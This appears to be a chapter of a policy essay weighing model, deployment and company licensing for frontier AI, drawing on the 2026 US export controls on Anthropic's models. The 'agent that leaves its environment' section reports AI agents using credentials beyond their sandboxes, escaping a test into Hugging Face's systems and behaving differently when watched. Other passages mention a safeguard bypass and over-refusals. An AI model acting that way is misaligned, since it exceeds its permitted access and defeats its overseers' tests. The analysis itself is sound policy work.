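Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early and detailed case for licensing the most advanced models. The authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were concerned with general-purpose models that could severely endanger the public, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They saw three problems:

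- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, during training or after release.
- Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model.
- Models spread quickly through publication, theft or imitation.

They concluded that rules for particular industries would not address some of the worst risks. A regulator can inspect a hospital or a power company, but a criminal who wants a model's help with an attack won't seek approval.

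The proposed remedy combined safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences. A developer might need one licence to train a model and another to release it widely. The proposal compared the training licence to the certificate that US law requires for experimental aircraft, which can crash before they are sold.

They thought licences made sense only for the riskiest work and could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that early rules might become outdated, slow safety research and favour large companies.

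### Copies that nobody has approved

Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one costs far less. Many more people can therefore misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT.

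Anyone with a stolen copy of the model can write a new harness without the limits in a joint approval. A model licence would not restrain a thief either. It could help only before the theft, by requiring good security or by forbidding the developer to build a model that would be too dangerous if stolen. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making protection against theft a condition of the training licence. Enforcing that condition would mean inspecting the developer's networks and staff checks, which are features of the company rather than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a foreign government that steals a secret training method and uses it to build its own model. Testing the original model would not reveal that the developer had guarded the method badly.

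Open release is a better argument for approving models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't add a filter, watch how people use the model or withdraw it. Anderljung and colleagues generally favour open publication, which makes AI cheaper and lets outside researchers study it. For a dangerous model, they suggest waiting until the developer can show that release is safe, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the software's maker has had time to fix it.

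A licence would probably delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Outside researchers took about two years to reproduce and publish a system like AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A national licence also doesn't bind developers abroad. After OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, in September 2024, China's DeepSeek was among the companies that adopted the same approach. A delay of seven months could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws that the new model could exploit.

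### Abilities that are dangerous anywhere

Hacking is the clearest recent example of an ability that matters wherever a model runs. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

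The manufacturer could safely pay invoices with a model that has this ability, because the harness doesn't let the agent browse the web. But the same model might also be available to millions of chatbot users, who don't need a joint approval. Refusing the manufacturer's application would not make the chatbot safer.

An authority that approved the model would have to decide which version to test. Anthropic has released one model in two configurations with different safeguards. Testing the more heavily guarded configuration would help testers assess the risks from ordinary customers, but a thief would get the weights without the filters around them. To assess the risks of theft or open release, testers therefore need to examine the model without those filters.

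Testers also need a good harness, because a plain one can hide an ability, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Anderljung and colleagues likewise list ways users can make a released model more capable, such as extra training or new tools. If testers find a dangerous ability, the authority knows that the model has it, but someone with better tools may later find one that the testers missed.

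Even a correct finding about a model's hacking ability doesn't settle what to do, because defenders need to find software flaws too. A licence that keeps this ability from attackers may also keep it from the people who protect hospital computer systems.

### When the US required a licence

In June 2026 the US government used a model licence for the first time, with little warning. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

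*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

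On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and customers regained access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

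If the manufacturer's agent had used Fable 5, it would have stopped for almost three weeks. More than 1,200 invoices would have needed a clerk or another approved model, although the dispute had nothing to do with invoices. A drawback of controlling models is that anyone who relies on one can lose it because of what somebody else might do with it.

The way the government acted made the burden worse. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that policy was being made through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had previously held that using software remotely was not an export.

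The episode is weaker evidence against a licence with published rules. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The United States now has part of what Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under a June executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The government had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered, though Anderljung and colleagues had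 wanted public safety standards to come first.

### Before any customer applies

A developer can use a new model internally before it sells access to anyone. An authority that waited for the first customer's application would miss this use. Anderljung and colleagues point out that some models may never go on sale, because the developer can use them to produce something else and sell that instead.

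Internal use may also be riskier than outside use. In its August 2026 risk report, which also discusses unreleased models, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from outside use "unlikely compared with internal usage", at least for misbehaviour that it knows about or that appears only in particular contexts. One reason to worry is that a developer's agents may help build or monitor its next models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a badly behaved model in that position could pass its faults on to them.

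However, internal use is also a deployment. The developer is the operator, its own computers are the environment, and its employees are the supervising staff. If the law required joint approval before the first internal use, the authority could ask questions that a test of the model alone would leave out: what the agent may change, who checks its work, and whether it can reach the systems that monitor it.

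A developer may also use several models together. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but the two could be dangerous together. An inspector who could examine the whole company would be more likely to notice the danger.

### An agent that leaves its environment

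A capable AI agent can sometimes change the conditions on which its approval depends, whereas the autopilot at Munich, which followed a distorted radio beam, could not have moved the antenna. An agent might use a password it was never meant to have, or find a gap in its sandbox, the isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. Claude's workarounds on real websites, described earlier, were mostly minor examples.

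Anthropic reported in November 2026 that, in tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

Both figures would be lower across real tasks, because most presumably don't offer such an easy way out. If one task in 10,000 does, and the models behave as they did in the tests, a million tasks would contain 100 such openings. Mythos 5.2 would use about three of them and Mythos 5 about 39. If one task in 100 had an opening, the numbers would be 310 and 3,900. How often openings occur depends on the operator's security, which the authority can't assess by testing the model.

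The models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test, so the real rates could be higher or lower even where an opening exists. Using an outside file is also not always harmful. The figures are better evidence of the difference between the two models. An operator with an imperfect sandbox would have good reason to prefer Mythos 5.2, and an authority would have good reason to ask which model the operator planned to use.

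The operator's choices matter too. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report that recent Claude models reached outside their sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases designed to tempt them, though they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Measures that an operator can apply at deployment cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%, enough to lower a rate of 30% to 1.2%.

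A joint approval can therefore address some of this risk, provided that the authority doesn't assume the sandbox is secure. But an agent that escapes can harm people who had no part in the approval. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which was not a participant in the test. The operator's promise to accept its own losses would not protect such a company.

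### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that advanced AI may need regulation, but they think it should not start with the model. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI had just released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Caputo (2025) similarly argues that rules based on the scale of early training work less well once progress comes from elsewhere.

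It is also hard to say when a model is new. Developers adjust models, combine them and put them in different harnesses. If every small change required an application, the authority would have the backlog described in the previous section. If only large changes did, a developer could avoid applying by making a series of small ones. If dangerous abilities triggered the requirement, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

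Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend heavily on advanced AI. Such a company might have to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, however it divided its work into models. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht also favors policy aimed at the companies that build AI, and at who controls the data, computing power and models, rather than rules for products.

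Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that this approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller companies behind the leaders, and they say they have no very good answer for that case. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

Companies also need outside standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. An inspector who checked only whether a company followed its own policy could approve a company that had just relaxed that policy.

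### Regulating the use instead

Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) argues against regulating how developers build AI. He wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He argues that no single law governs how people build computers, but the law holds people responsible when they use one to commit a crime or harm a consumer.

This works well when the culprit is easy to find and can pay for the damage. If the manufacturer's agent pays the wrong supplier, for example, ordinary contract law may be enough. It works less well when the attacker is anonymous or the damage is too great for anyone to repair. It also doesn't help much if the fault is in the model itself, because a user can't be expected to notice that a model has learned in training to deceive people.

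Rules on how AI is used can be burdensome too. In 2025 Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk assessments when AI affected decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The bill would have applied to far more companies than a rule for a few large developers.

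Ritchie argues against the use-based view in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, saying that if engineers thought their aircraft had a one-in-five chance of crashing, we would regulate the design of planes and not just their use. The comparison supports approving models, but not models alone, because the FAA approves the design of a landing system and then also examines each airline that wants to use it in fog.

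### Matching approvals to risks

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to decide which harm to prevent before choosing a rule. The table applies that advice to the three kinds of approval. "Deployment" here means joint approval.

| Risk | Model approval | Deployment approval | Company approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Can forbid building a model too dangerous to lose | No help once the thief has a copy | Best placed to check security |
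| A developer publishes dangerous weights | Best placed, if it comes before release | Covers only operators who apply | Helps if the developer is large enough to be covered |
| Chatbot users get help with a serious attack | Best placed to find the ability | Little help | Can check filters and monitoring |
| A developer misuses or loses control of a model internally | Helps only if required before internal use | Can limit access and check supervision | Best placed to see all internal uses |
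| An agent leaves its sandbox | Shows how readily the model does so | Best placed to check the sandbox | Can require investigation and reporting |
| A bank's agent pays forged invoices | Measures some of the model's errors | Best placed to test limits and reviewers | Can check the bank's general controls |
| A hospital's agent lacks a recent test result | Little help | Best placed to check the records it sees | Can check how the hospital handles incidents |

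The last two rows are the main argument against approving only models. A model could pass every medical examination and still recommend a dangerous dose because the hospital had not connected it to the laboratory's records. A bank's reviewers could approve whatever a model proposed. No licence for the model, however strict, would reveal either problem.

A strict licence could also make the model less useful to both. Suppose a developer has to filter requests, and one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt at an attack. Out of ten million requests, a filter that blocks 99% of those attempts and 1% of harmless requests would block 99 attempts and about 100,000 harmless requests.

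Developers can reduce this burden. Pogorelec reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If so, many of the earlier refusals were probably unnecessary. An authority could therefore limit how many harmless requests a model blocks, as well as how many dangerous ones it allows.

It could also limit the licence to a few severe risks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes this kind of mix of model and company regulation. The proposal would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would test the models for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking and loss of control, and inspect the company's safety practices. The rules would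 cover developers' internal use of their models.

Officials could halt a dangerous model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The judge would need substantial evidence of severe present or imminent harm. Under that rule, the government could still have stopped Fable 5 overnight in June, but would have had to defend the decision in court within days.

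The spending limit exempts small companies, but a developer that spent $50 million on an efficient model and published the weights would also not need anyone's approval, even if the model could do everything the licence was meant to control.
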